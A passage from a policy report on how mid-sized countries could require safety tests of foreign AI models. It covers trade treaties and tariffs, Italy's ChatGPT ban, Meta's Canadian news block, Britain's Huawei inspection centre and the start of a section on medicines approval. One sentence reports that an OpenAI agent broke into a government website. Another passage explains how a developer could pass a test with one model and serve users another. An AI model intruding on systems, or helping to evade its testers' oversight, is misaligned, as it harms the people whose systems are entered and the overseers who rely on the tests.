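| What testers ask for | Does the CPTPP clause forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Answers through an API, with the filters on or off | No, because the testers see only what the model writes |
| Evaluation results and safety documents | No, unless the developer has to attach code |
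| A copy of the weights | Probably not, since weights are numbers that training produces, not instructions that people wrote |
| The program that runs the weights | Yes for the readable version, no for one already converted into machine form |
| The code used for training | Yes |

Most of AISI's present work belongs in the first two rows. The main uncertainty is whether the clause protecting source code also covers model weights. A developer could argue that it does, because weights do the job that source code does in ordinary software, and because the clause is meant to protect trade secrets and the weights are the most valuable one. The text does not say that weights are covered, however, and a country can avoid the argument by requiring access through an API.

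The clause also protects only software owned by a person or company of another CPTPP country. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia are members, but the United States and South Korea are not. An American developer therefore cannot rely on the clause against a British test unless, for instance, a subsidiary in a member country owns the software. Canada's agreement with the United States and Mexico, however, has a stricter version that also covers algorithms expressed in source code. It lets a regulator demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, so a Canadian official could probably use it to look into one worrying model but would have trouble routinely demanding the code of every model. The CPTPP also lets a member take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security interests, which gives governments much more latitude than the WTO's exception.

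American support for such clauses has varied. In October 2023 Joe Biden's administration stopped pushing, in the WTO's talks on digital trade, for a ban on governments requiring companies to disclose source code. According to Byline Times (2025), it argued that trade aims had to leave room for "the right to regulate in the public interest". By 2025 Donald Trump was returning to the earlier US position.

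### Tariffs as the more immediate threat

Trade treaties leave room for a well-designed safety test, so the bigger risk to a government planning one is American tariffs that no treaty authorises. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum warning of investigations and tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations discriminate against American companies. CER's *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* (2025) points out that several of his appointees are harsh critics of the biggest technology firms, but Trump still treats the firms as national champions when foreigners regulate them.

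Canada gave way fastest. It had passed a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and promised a new tariff within a week. Two days later Canada said it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. But the two governments missed their July deadline for a deal, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. Other governments can conclude that a threat against a digital rule may be serious and that dropping the rule may gain them little.

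South Korea made its concession in advance, in a joint fact sheet with the United States published on 14 November 2025. The two governments promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services. The text mentions platform regulation and the fees that Korean networks want from heavy users such as Netflix. It does not mention AI tests, and it is a political understanding that no court will enforce. But in the same document the United States agreed to reduce its tariff on Korean cars to 15%, and South Korea risked losing that reduction if Washington decided that a new rule was an unnecessary barrier. The wording is close to the WTO's, but here the American government can both bring the complaint and decide whether it is justified.

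Britain's technology deal with the United States is legally even weaker. The two governments signed the memorandum in September 2025, during Trump's state visit, and companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. The governments agreed to work together on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. That phrase imposes no specific obligation, so a test before sale would not breach it, though an American official could cite it in a complaint.

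Within three months, in December 2025, the US had reportedly pulled back from the deal, partly over Britain's digital services tax (ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*). Food standards and Britain's online safety rules were also in dispute. Talks had restarted by February 2026. In late October, Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, described the deal as tentatively back under negotiation but only partly revived, with no agreement on the tax or online safety. By then companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges.

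Britain's digital services tax is a useful test of how well tariff threats work. It takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Trump first threatened tariffs over it in 2020. Ventura (2026) reports in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that in August 2026 his administration warned that a 100% tariff was "not a bluff", and the British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax. Kirkwood cites a report that ministers would replace it only once a global solution existed. Britain was still collecting the tax in October. A mid-sized economy can evidently keep a digital rule under pressure for years, though this does some harm to its other negotiations.

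Pressure of this kind also discourages new rules where there is no existing law to withdraw. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats assured Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

American companies also want to change how fines are calculated. The Disruptive Competition Project, a policy site run by CCIA, wants a British-American digital agreement to base fines on a company's domestic turnover instead of its worldwide turnover. On the earlier figures, a 3% fine in Britain would then cost Anthropic between $28 million and $65 million, instead of about $2 billion. A small market would lose its only way to impose a penalty that is large for the whole company.

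### What a tariff adds to the country's decision

South Korea's cost-benefit inequality should include the risk of a tariff as well as the risk of losing a model. An extra 10 percentage points on all of the country's exports to the United States would amount to about $13 billion a year. If Korean companies bore half of that, they would lose $6.4 billion a year. A test that avoided $500 million of expected harm a year, as in the earlier example, would then be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of such a tariff by less than 8 percentage points. If the test avoided only $100 million because most of the danger came by routes that a national test cannot block, the limit would be 1.6 points.

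Tariffs imposed in response to a safety test would hurt carmakers and steelworkers rather than the AI developer, so they will lobby against the test even though they have nothing to do with AI. A developer that objects to a test can therefore apply more pressure by complaining to Washington than by threatening to leave.

The danger may be smaller than the figures imply, since these disputes all concerned taxes, platform rules or online speech. A tax takes money from American companies every year, whereas a test through an API costs them little and may help their customers trust them. California and New York have also passed safety laws for frontier developers, and New York's will require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, so an American official would find it awkward to call a similar Korean duty discriminatory. Refusing to let a model onto the market would look much more like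 a trade barrier than requiring reports would.

Australia may soon be a better test case than South Korea. In November 2026 its government announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier developers that want to do business there, and for a new regulator to supervise them. OpenAI had told the government in September that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and ministers thought the company had disclosed too little. The government has not yet decided which models the law will cover or when it will take effect.

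## Italy and ChatGPT, Canada and Meta: what happened when access was cut

In 2023 two American companies withdrew services from mid-sized economies after the authorities there demanded changes. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy over a privacy order, altered the service and returned after four weeks. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers, and had not restored it by early December 2026. Although neither dispute concerned safety tests, both companies had to choose between complying and withdrawing a service, as an AI developer would under a market-access condition. Both governments also saw the effects of losing a service they had tried to regulate.

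### Italy's order and OpenAI's return

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models.

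OpenAI itself shut out users in Italy, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. The authority did not tell internet providers to block anything. OpenAI immediately confirmed that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law.

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the authority's board by video two days later. On 11 April the authority set nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet seven of them, and promised to suspend the ban once it had. OpenAI had to:

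- explain on its website how it used personal data in training, including to people who had never used ChatGPT
- let people in Italy object to this use, and correct false statements about them or, if that was technically impossible, erase their data
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their chats
- show users the privacy notice and ask their age before letting them back in

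The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites by 15 May. By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for age checks that would keep out children under 13 and teenagers who lacked a parent's consent.

ChatGPT reopened in Italy on 28 April, two days before the main deadline, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported. The order required the new tools only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) noted.

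None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model or postpone the next one. The demand to correct false statements came closest, and the authority had allowed for OpenAI being unable to do this. The first age check relied on the age users typed in. Italy therefore got quick changes to the service around the model, which are much cheaper than changes to the model itself.

The authority also had more influence before the service reopened than afterwards. It later accused OpenAI of failing to run the information campaign properly and of having no adequate system for checking ages. Both had been due after ChatGPT's return, when OpenAI had already regained access to the Italian market. A government that wants lasting changes may get better results by keeping a product off the market until the developer has made all of them.

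### How European law helped Italy and then stopped it

The order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies throughout the EU. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so any other national authority could have copied Italy's order on its own territory within days.

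In April the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate their work, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The review of OpenAI would continue there after ChatGPT returned to Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). By satisfying Italy, OpenAI could hope to avoid similar orders elsewhere in Europe.

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, responsibility for the case later passed from Italy to Ireland. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary six days before the order, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised it as the company's European base. Italy had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and continued them. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called this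 the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It held that a case moves to the lead authority if the company acquires a European base before a final decision. The Italian authority had referred the ongoing violations to Ireland but argued that it could punish the completed ones itself. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

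A national authority can still take urgent provisional measures for up to three months. Italy could therefore probably repeat a four-week block, but Ireland would lead any case for a lasting order or a fine. A developer has some choice of regulator because it decides where in the EU to put its office.

Britain and South Korea are outside the EU and would handle such a case themselves from beginning to end. But a company that left either country would not have to expect the same order from 26 others. South Korea has still obtained privacy changes on its own. In February 2025 its privacy regulator persuaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its app, and DeepSeek restored them in late April after revising its privacy policy.

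### What the block cost Italian programmers

The sudden ban let economists measure how losing access to a chatbot affects people's work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italians' output after the ban with the change in Austria and France over the same days. The difference between those changes is the effect of the ban if output in all three countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

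On an average day, 2.4% of programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a finished version of a program. That share fell by about half, or 1.2 percentage points, for two working days and then recovered. There was no significant change in broader measures of output, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

In June 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a different result. It covered over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before the ban began and four after. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, with a small fall in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and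 Raschky think beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes because they were slow to notice them.

*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of language models in software development, instead estimated that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Whether the measured effect is positive or negative thus depends on whose output is counted and how. None of the studies found large, lasting damage, but they cover only the first days of a ban on one product, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

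The loss would probably be larger now, because AI can do far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT could in early 2023. But businesses can still switch to a competitor if only one developer leaves, and the Italian results support the earlier assumption that losing one developer harms a country much less than losing all of them.

The same research found that many Italians looked for ways round the ban. For their first study, Kreitmeir and Raschky collected daily data from 25 EU countries on Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and on the use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had followed Italy's path before the ban. After the ban, the use of such tools rose significantly more in the real Italy. *Beyond Code* found that searches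 for VPNs returned to their old level when ChatGPT came back. Neither source could measure how many people reached ChatGPT this way.

### Canada's law and Meta's news block

Canada's Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, requires large platforms that make news available to Canadians to bargain with news businesses over payment. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses one side's final offer. The communications regulator, the CRTC, can exempt a platform that has already reached adequate agreements. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a government briefing for the culture minister, gives the reason for the law: Google and Facebook receive nearly 75% of Canada's online advertising revenue, which was C$18.4 billion in 2024.

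Meta began removing news in August 2023, four months before the Act took effect. Google had also said it would remove news links, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The money goes to a single non-profit, the Canadian Journalism Collective, which divides it among news businesses. In return, the CRTC granted Google a five-year exemption in October 2024. According to Canadian Heritage, the Collective distributed more than C$96 million to 459 businesses in the first year.

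The Media Ecosystem Observatory, run by McGill University and the University of Toronto, estimated in August 2024 that engagement with Canadian news outlets on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by 85%. It also found that about 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media altogether. The loss of income is harder to establish. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, cites an auditor's report in which some recipients of Google's money said they had earned more before the block. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from a union that represents media workers, counts 142 local outlets that closed in five years, but outlets were already closing before Meta acted.

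The government did not repeal the law, and in January 2026 it said it had "no intention" of changing it, according to *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026). By the summer it was reportedly close to a compromise with Meta. *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cites a Politico report, based on an unnamed official's account, that Meta would stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective. In return, Canada would exempt Meta from the Act, leaving it paying publishers nothing under the law. The proposal was part of trade talks with the United States, which Canada broke off in August.

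The dispute was still unresolved in early December. Rachel Curran, Meta's policy director in Canada, expected the trade talks to settle it and hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, took this to mean that Meta expected Canada to give way as it had over its digital services tax. On 2 December Unifor urged the government to reject any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year. Meanwhile, Canadian taxpayers have taken on more of the cost. Geist counts roughly C$1.5 billion of new or renewed support for culture and news in the 2026 budget.

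Canada had reason to think that Meta would come back sooner. In February 2021, while Australia's parliament was debating a similar law, Facebook removed news for Australian users and took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services. News returned within about a week, after the government offered amendments. Under the amendments, the treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it, and give notice so that the two sides could try mediation.

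Facebook then signed deals with several large publishers. The law applied only to platforms that the treasurer named, so Facebook could pay publishers without facing compulsory arbitration. In March 2024, when the government had still not applied the law to any platform, Meta said it would not renew the deals. Australia obtained three years of payments by agreeing not to use its strongest power, compulsory arbitration, much as Canada obtained payments from Google by granting it an exemption.

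### Why OpenAI changed its service, Google paid and Meta left

OpenAI had almost no Italian profit to protect. It said in December 2024 that its €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €0.8 million. Meeting the nine conditions may well have cost more than that. In the developer's inequality, the whole EU market and the sales OpenAI could expect there in later years justified this expense.

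OpenAI also had unusually little to lose from the precedent it would set by complying, because the other EU countries already had the same law and the company could not escape it by leaving Italy. The American government made no public threat on the company's behalf.

Meta could withdraw much more cheaply, because the Act applied only to platforms that made news available. It removed the news and kept its Canadian users and advertisers. Canadian officials had estimated that Meta would have to pay about C$62 million a year and Google C$172 million. If Meta received C$4.6 billion in advertising revenue, a third of the two companies' combined total, and half of that was profit, removing news would cost it less than paying as long as its advertising revenue fell by less than 2.7%. Meta said that links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and early traffic data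 showed no fall in Canadians' use of Facebook.

Google had more to lose by removing news, because users who can't find something on one search engine can try another in seconds. On the same assumptions, C$100 million was about 1% of its Canadian advertising revenue. The settlement also cost 42% less than officials had estimated and spared Google arbitration with hundreds of publishers. Other governments could copy the lump sum, but the deal did not set a price per link, which might have cost Google far more worldwide.

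Meta had a stronger reason to worry about precedent in 2023 than in 2021. Australia had passed its law, Canada had followed, and legislators in California and New Zealand were considering their own. Giving way in Canada would have encouraged those legislators.

Canada was in a weak bargaining position because Meta's withdrawal hurt the news outlets that the law was meant to help. The government wanted them to get more money, but they lost readers instead. This is less of a problem with a safety test, because if a developer refuses the test and withdraws its model, the country loses the model's benefits but also avoids much of the danger to local users. Italy's order had the same advantage, since OpenAI stopped collecting Italians' chats as soon as it closed the service.

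AI developers could still do what Meta did and withdraw only the part of their business that the law covers. If a test applied only to models above a threshold of computing power, a developer could keep selling a model just below it and withhold its best one. It would then keep most of its customers for some time, and businesses that wanted the better model would complain to the government. Testing a developer's whole range would make leaving more expensive, but it would also require more testers and put more of the country's AI supply at risk.

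### How a country can keep a model out

In Italy and Canada the companies did the blocking themselves. A developer can estimate where users are from their internet addresses, and can also ask for a phone number or a billing address. A VPN gets around the first check but not the others, so a developer that wants to keep a country's residents out can do so fairly well. A developer that wants only to meet the literal terms of an order may check just internet addresses.

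VPNs also slightly reduce the pressure on the developer, because people who evade the block may keep paying. On the earlier estimates, leaving Britain would cost Anthropic $460 million to $1,090 million a year in profit. If a quarter of that business continued through VPNs, the loss would fall to between $345 million and $820 million. The effect on safety depends on who gets through, since a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one working account.

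News also gets past Meta's block, but in a different way. Meta told the CRTC that it blocks the websites, pages and accounts it has identified as news outlets, but it did not address screenshots or copied text (Karadeglija, 2026). *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that some smaller outlets also post news agency stories on Meta's platforms every day.

In February a group of independent television stations asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain with them. LITS's *Application of the local independent television station group* (2026) argues that Meta still makes their news available. Meta had already told the group that the Act does not apply to it, and did not respond to the application. The CRTC had not decided by late November. To avoid this dispute, a law on AI models would need to state how hard a developer must try to keep residents out before it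 counts as having stopped offering its model.

If a foreign developer ignores an order, the government can turn to companies it can reach more easily, such as internet providers, which can block the developer's website. Users can get round a block with a VPN, and sometimes by changing a setting on their device. Providers may also block unrelated services, because these often share addresses with the blocked site. In October 2024 Italy's system for blocking pirated sports broadcasts mistakenly cut off part of Google Drive for several hours.

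Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country, and both do too much business in most countries to refuse a lawful order lightly. But people who have already installed the app can usually keep it, and anyone can still open the developer's website. When DeepSeek suspended downloads in South Korea, existing users could keep using the app and the website stayed available. Removal from the stores slows the spread of a new product much more than it affects an established one.

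A government can also forbid banks and card companies from processing payments to a developer. The United States has used this method against illegal online gambling since 2006. It hurts a company that depends on subscriptions, but it would not affect people with free accounts. Paying users could use a foreign card or buy access from a reseller abroad whose name on the bank statement reveals little about the purchase. Payment rules therefore reduce the developer's income more reliably than they stop people from using its model.

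Cloud hosts are a better point of control for business use. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft know their corporate customers and have local offices, contracts and staff. They can switch off one model for customers in one country within days. A multinational company could still use the model through a subsidiary elsewhere, and a local firm might use it unknowingly through software that runs on foreign servers. During Italy's ban, programmers could keep using OpenAI's technology through GitHub Copilot because the order covered only ChatGPT. A rule meant to keep out a model therefore has to cover the products that other companies build on it. Even then, it cannot prevent the use of open weights that someone has already downloaded.

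Public procurement is the easiest of these measures because a government can set conditions on its own purchases without restricting anyone else's. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices, within weeks of the app becoming popular. Staff can still use a banned model on their own phones, and suppliers may build it into software that the government buys. The pressure on the developer is also limited to the value of public contracts. But hospitals, schools, tax offices and the armed forces are large customers, and private buyers may follow their lead. A mid-sized economy could begin by requiring a safety test for the models its own departments use, leaving the rest of the market open while officials learned how well the test worked.

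## Britain's inspection centre for Huawei equipment

Britain's controls on telecoms equipment went well beyond setting conditions on public purchases. From 2010 it let phone companies keep buying from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei while vetted testers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the equipment's software. Huawei paid for this Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, supervised its work. The testers found hundreds of flaws and had many of them fixed. The government nevertheless ordered Huawei's equipment out of the 5G mobile networks in July 2020, because a new American export rule had disrupted the company's supply of chips.

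### Why Huawei paid for its own inspection

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion upgrade, and signed the contract in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a parliamentary report. A 1984 law allowed the government to make operators buy only approved products. Officials thought using it would damage trade and diplomacy too much, and the government would have had to compensate BT.

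Other operators then bought Huawei equipment, and in 2010 the government asked the company to set up an inspection centre. By then Huawei's equipment was already in the networks, so Britain could no longer exclude the company cheaply.

Huawei also wanted British approval to help it in other countries. Australia shut it out of a national broadband project in 2012, and a committee of the US Congress called its equipment a security risk the same year. The Intelligence and Security Committee thought Huawei had a strong commercial reason to prove itself in Britain to foreign governments. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reported that Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries, some of which were interested in copying the centre.

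The centre was cheap by comparison. If each of 40 staff cost £200,000 a year, including premises and equipment, Huawei would have paid £8 million, or 0.04% of its turnover of about £20 billion. The goodwill could easily outweigh the cost of the test in the developer's inequality. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain from British approval, since they already sell in most rich countries without it. A Chinese AI developer that foreign governments distrust would be in a position more like Huawei's.

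### How the centre worked

The testers were Huawei employees, but they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave. The first director, a former deputy director of GCHQ, controlled the centre's budget and hiring.

A product went through the following steps, which the HCSEC Oversight Board describes in its *Annual Report 2018* and *Annual Report 2020*:

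1. The operators, the centre and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, agreed on a programme for the year. The NCSC had the final say and wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.
2. Huawei supplied the equipment and its source code.
3. The testers scanned the code with software tools and looked for weaknesses in the equipment, sometimes in a replica of an operator's network.
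4. They reported each flaw simultaneously to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters. If a flaw threatened the whole country, they could withhold the details from Huawei until the operators had protected their networks, as happened in 2019.

Huawei did not begin to release all the code the centre needed until March 2012. The Intelligence and Security Committee also objected that Huawei was effectively policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the testers. Darroch disagreed because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show their code to outsiders, and because taxpayers might have become liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers.

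The government instead gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments and set up the Oversight Board in 2014. Its members came from government, the operators and Huawei, whose representative was deputy chair. GCHQ could settle any disagreement, but the whole Board, including Huawei's representative, agreed on its critical reports from 2018 to 2021. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and found mostly minor problems. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did.

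Huawei had to submit to inspection, but the centre could not keep a product off the market if it failed. Operators used the centre voluntarily, and in 2013 only three of the five that bought from Huawei did. One operator later installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, and by 2018 had still not upgraded to a version that the centre could evaluate.

### What the testers found

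The Oversight Board was satisfied in its 2016 and 2017 reports that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei, but its next four reports were much more critical.

| Report | Year covered | Products evaluated | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | Only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks |
| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | Limited assurance; no material progress |
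| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | Individual flaws repaired; no overall improvement in quality |

The Board lowered its assurance in 2018 partly because the testers could not confirm that they were inspecting the right code. Many products also relied on another company's old operating system. Regular support for that system was due to end in 2020, but Huawei planned to support some of the products for longer.

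The *Annual Report 2019* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. In one year, the testers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, they found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe command the name of a safe one, so the code seemed to follow Huawei's security rules when it did not.

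Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, but the Board saw no detailed plan for the money. In 2019 the testers found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei's fix included a new command that could switch off other protections.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. But even if every defect found was an honest mistake, the testers could have missed a deliberate weakness. GCHQ had told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that nobody could check over a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. The reports show that Huawei fell short of good practice. Britain had no similar centre for Huawei's European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, so the reports do not show how much safer another supplier would have been.

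### Matching the inspected code to the network

The testers read source code, but network equipment runs a binary, which a program called a compiler produces by converting source code into machine form. Huawei could in principle have shown the testers one program and shipped another. To rule this out, the centre wanted to compile the source code and check that the result was equivalent to the binary in British networks.

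The centre's first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei did not deliver the full code until 2017. The testers then found that they could not reliably reproduce Huawei's binaries from that code. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code.

By mid-2018 the centre had succeeded with one product, but operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with other parts of their networks. By the end of 2019, nine years after opening, it had matched eight builds. The NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei was treating the work as a special project for Britain instead of changing how it normally built software.

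The centre also had to analyse each version of a product. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this and so could not rely on tests done in other countries. Similarly, a country can rely on a foreign AI test only if the model sold at home is the one the foreign regulator tested.

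An AI model that AISI tests before launch can likewise differ from the one people later use. After the test, the developer may train the model further, compress it to make it cheaper to run, or change the filters or hidden instructions around it. Users may then get a system that no tester has examined, under the same name as the one AISI tested.

Checking the model is easier in one respect, because testers do not need to rebuild it. They can calculate a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of another copy. But British operators had Huawei's binaries in their own equipment, whereas most AI customers receive only answers from the developer's servers, so a developer can supply the right fingerprint and still answer customers with a different model. Cryptographic proofs like Anthropic's FlashProve could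 close this gap if developers deployed them. If the weights are open, testers can check a downloaded copy directly, though users may alter theirs.

Until such proofs are in use, officials could open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the test questions after launch. They would probably notice a large change, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they could easily miss a small change in a rare dangerous ability. They also could not repeat the tests that AISI runs with the safeguards off. A law could require developers to report changes and specify which ones need a new test. Even a perfect match would prove only that the test results apply to the product in use, not that the product is secure, a point the Board made about Huawei's software.

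### How an American rule ended the arrangement

In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei in its 5G networks, but limited it to less sensitive parts and a share of at most 35% (Tech Monitor, 2020). The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American technology. Because the Banbury centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, the listing covered it too and delayed deliveries of some testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. The NCSC had thought it could manage the effects of the 2019 restrictions.

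On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips made abroad for Huawei with American technology or software. The NCSC expected this to affect Huawei's supplies within three to twelve months. Huawei offered to set aside enough stock to meet two British operators' needs for five years, according to the Telecoms.com article *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*.

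Besides facing a shortage, Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the centre would have to examine unfamiliar hardware as well as software. In *2020 Statement on Huawei*, Dowden (2020), then digital secretary, told MPs on 14 July that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future 5G equipment affected by the American rule. Operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government estimated that its 2020 decisions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

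The UK Government's *Draft Designated Vendor Direction*, the proposed legal order to operators, used the American rule to define some of the banned equipment. It prohibited any equipment whose manufacture or supply chain had changed because of that rule, with an exception for fixed-line fibre.

*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the new advice to a changed view of Huawei's ability to function as a supplier, not of China's intentions. It adds that British officials must have sensed that Washington would find another way to stop Huawei if the American rule failed. Domestic politics may also have mattered, as 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled against their own government in March to demand Huawei's eventual removal. But the NCSC's assessment had changed after the American rule, and the testers had not reported any dramatic new discovery.

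### What ten years of testing achieved

Testing gave Britain detailed knowledge of equipment that it was going to use anyway. The NCSC could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work meant that Huawei's defects were fairly well understood. The NCSC could also tell the company what to repair. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the circuit boards that used the old operating system. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter to fix. Huawei also repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*.

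The centre had much less influence on how Huawei wrote new software. The NCSC had asked for better control of code versions in 2010 and was still finding serious problems ten years later. Finding and fixing individual flaws also did not persuade Huawei's critics that the company would resist an order from the Chinese government. Inspectors cannot tell from source code what a company will put in a future update. A good test result for one AI model is likewise weak evidence of how its developer will behave under pressure.

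The centre's independence also depended on Huawei's cooperation. The director's written authority from Huawei to run it expired in December 2020, and the company renewed it late. That year a contractual matter connected with uncertainty over a new telecoms security bill also limited the NCSC's choice of products to test. An AI law could avoid these weaknesses by giving public testers their own budget and a legal right of access.

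The Huawei case also shows that refusing a product is expensive once it is part of the country's infrastructure. The European Union faced a similar cost in 2026 as it pushed for the removal of Chinese telecoms equipment. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) cites an estimate of up to $46 billion from GSMA Intelligence, part of the mobile industry's trade association. This was about three times what the European Commission had suggested, though operators have an interest in a high figure. A business can replace an AI model that it uses through an API without sending engineers to thousands of masts, but it still has to check that the new model works with its software, which is harder the more it has built around the old one.

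## Medicines in Britain after Brexit: a separate approval for a small market

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), can keep any drug off the market, whereas Huawei's inspectors could report a flaw but not stop a sale. Until the end of 2020 the MHRA worked within the EU's system, in which one approval covered every member state. Since then drug companies have needed a separate approval for Britain, which accounts for 2% to 3% of world drug sales. Most still apply, but usually later than in the United States and the EU. The MHRA bases most of its approvals of new drugs on other regulators' assessments.

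### How approval before sale works

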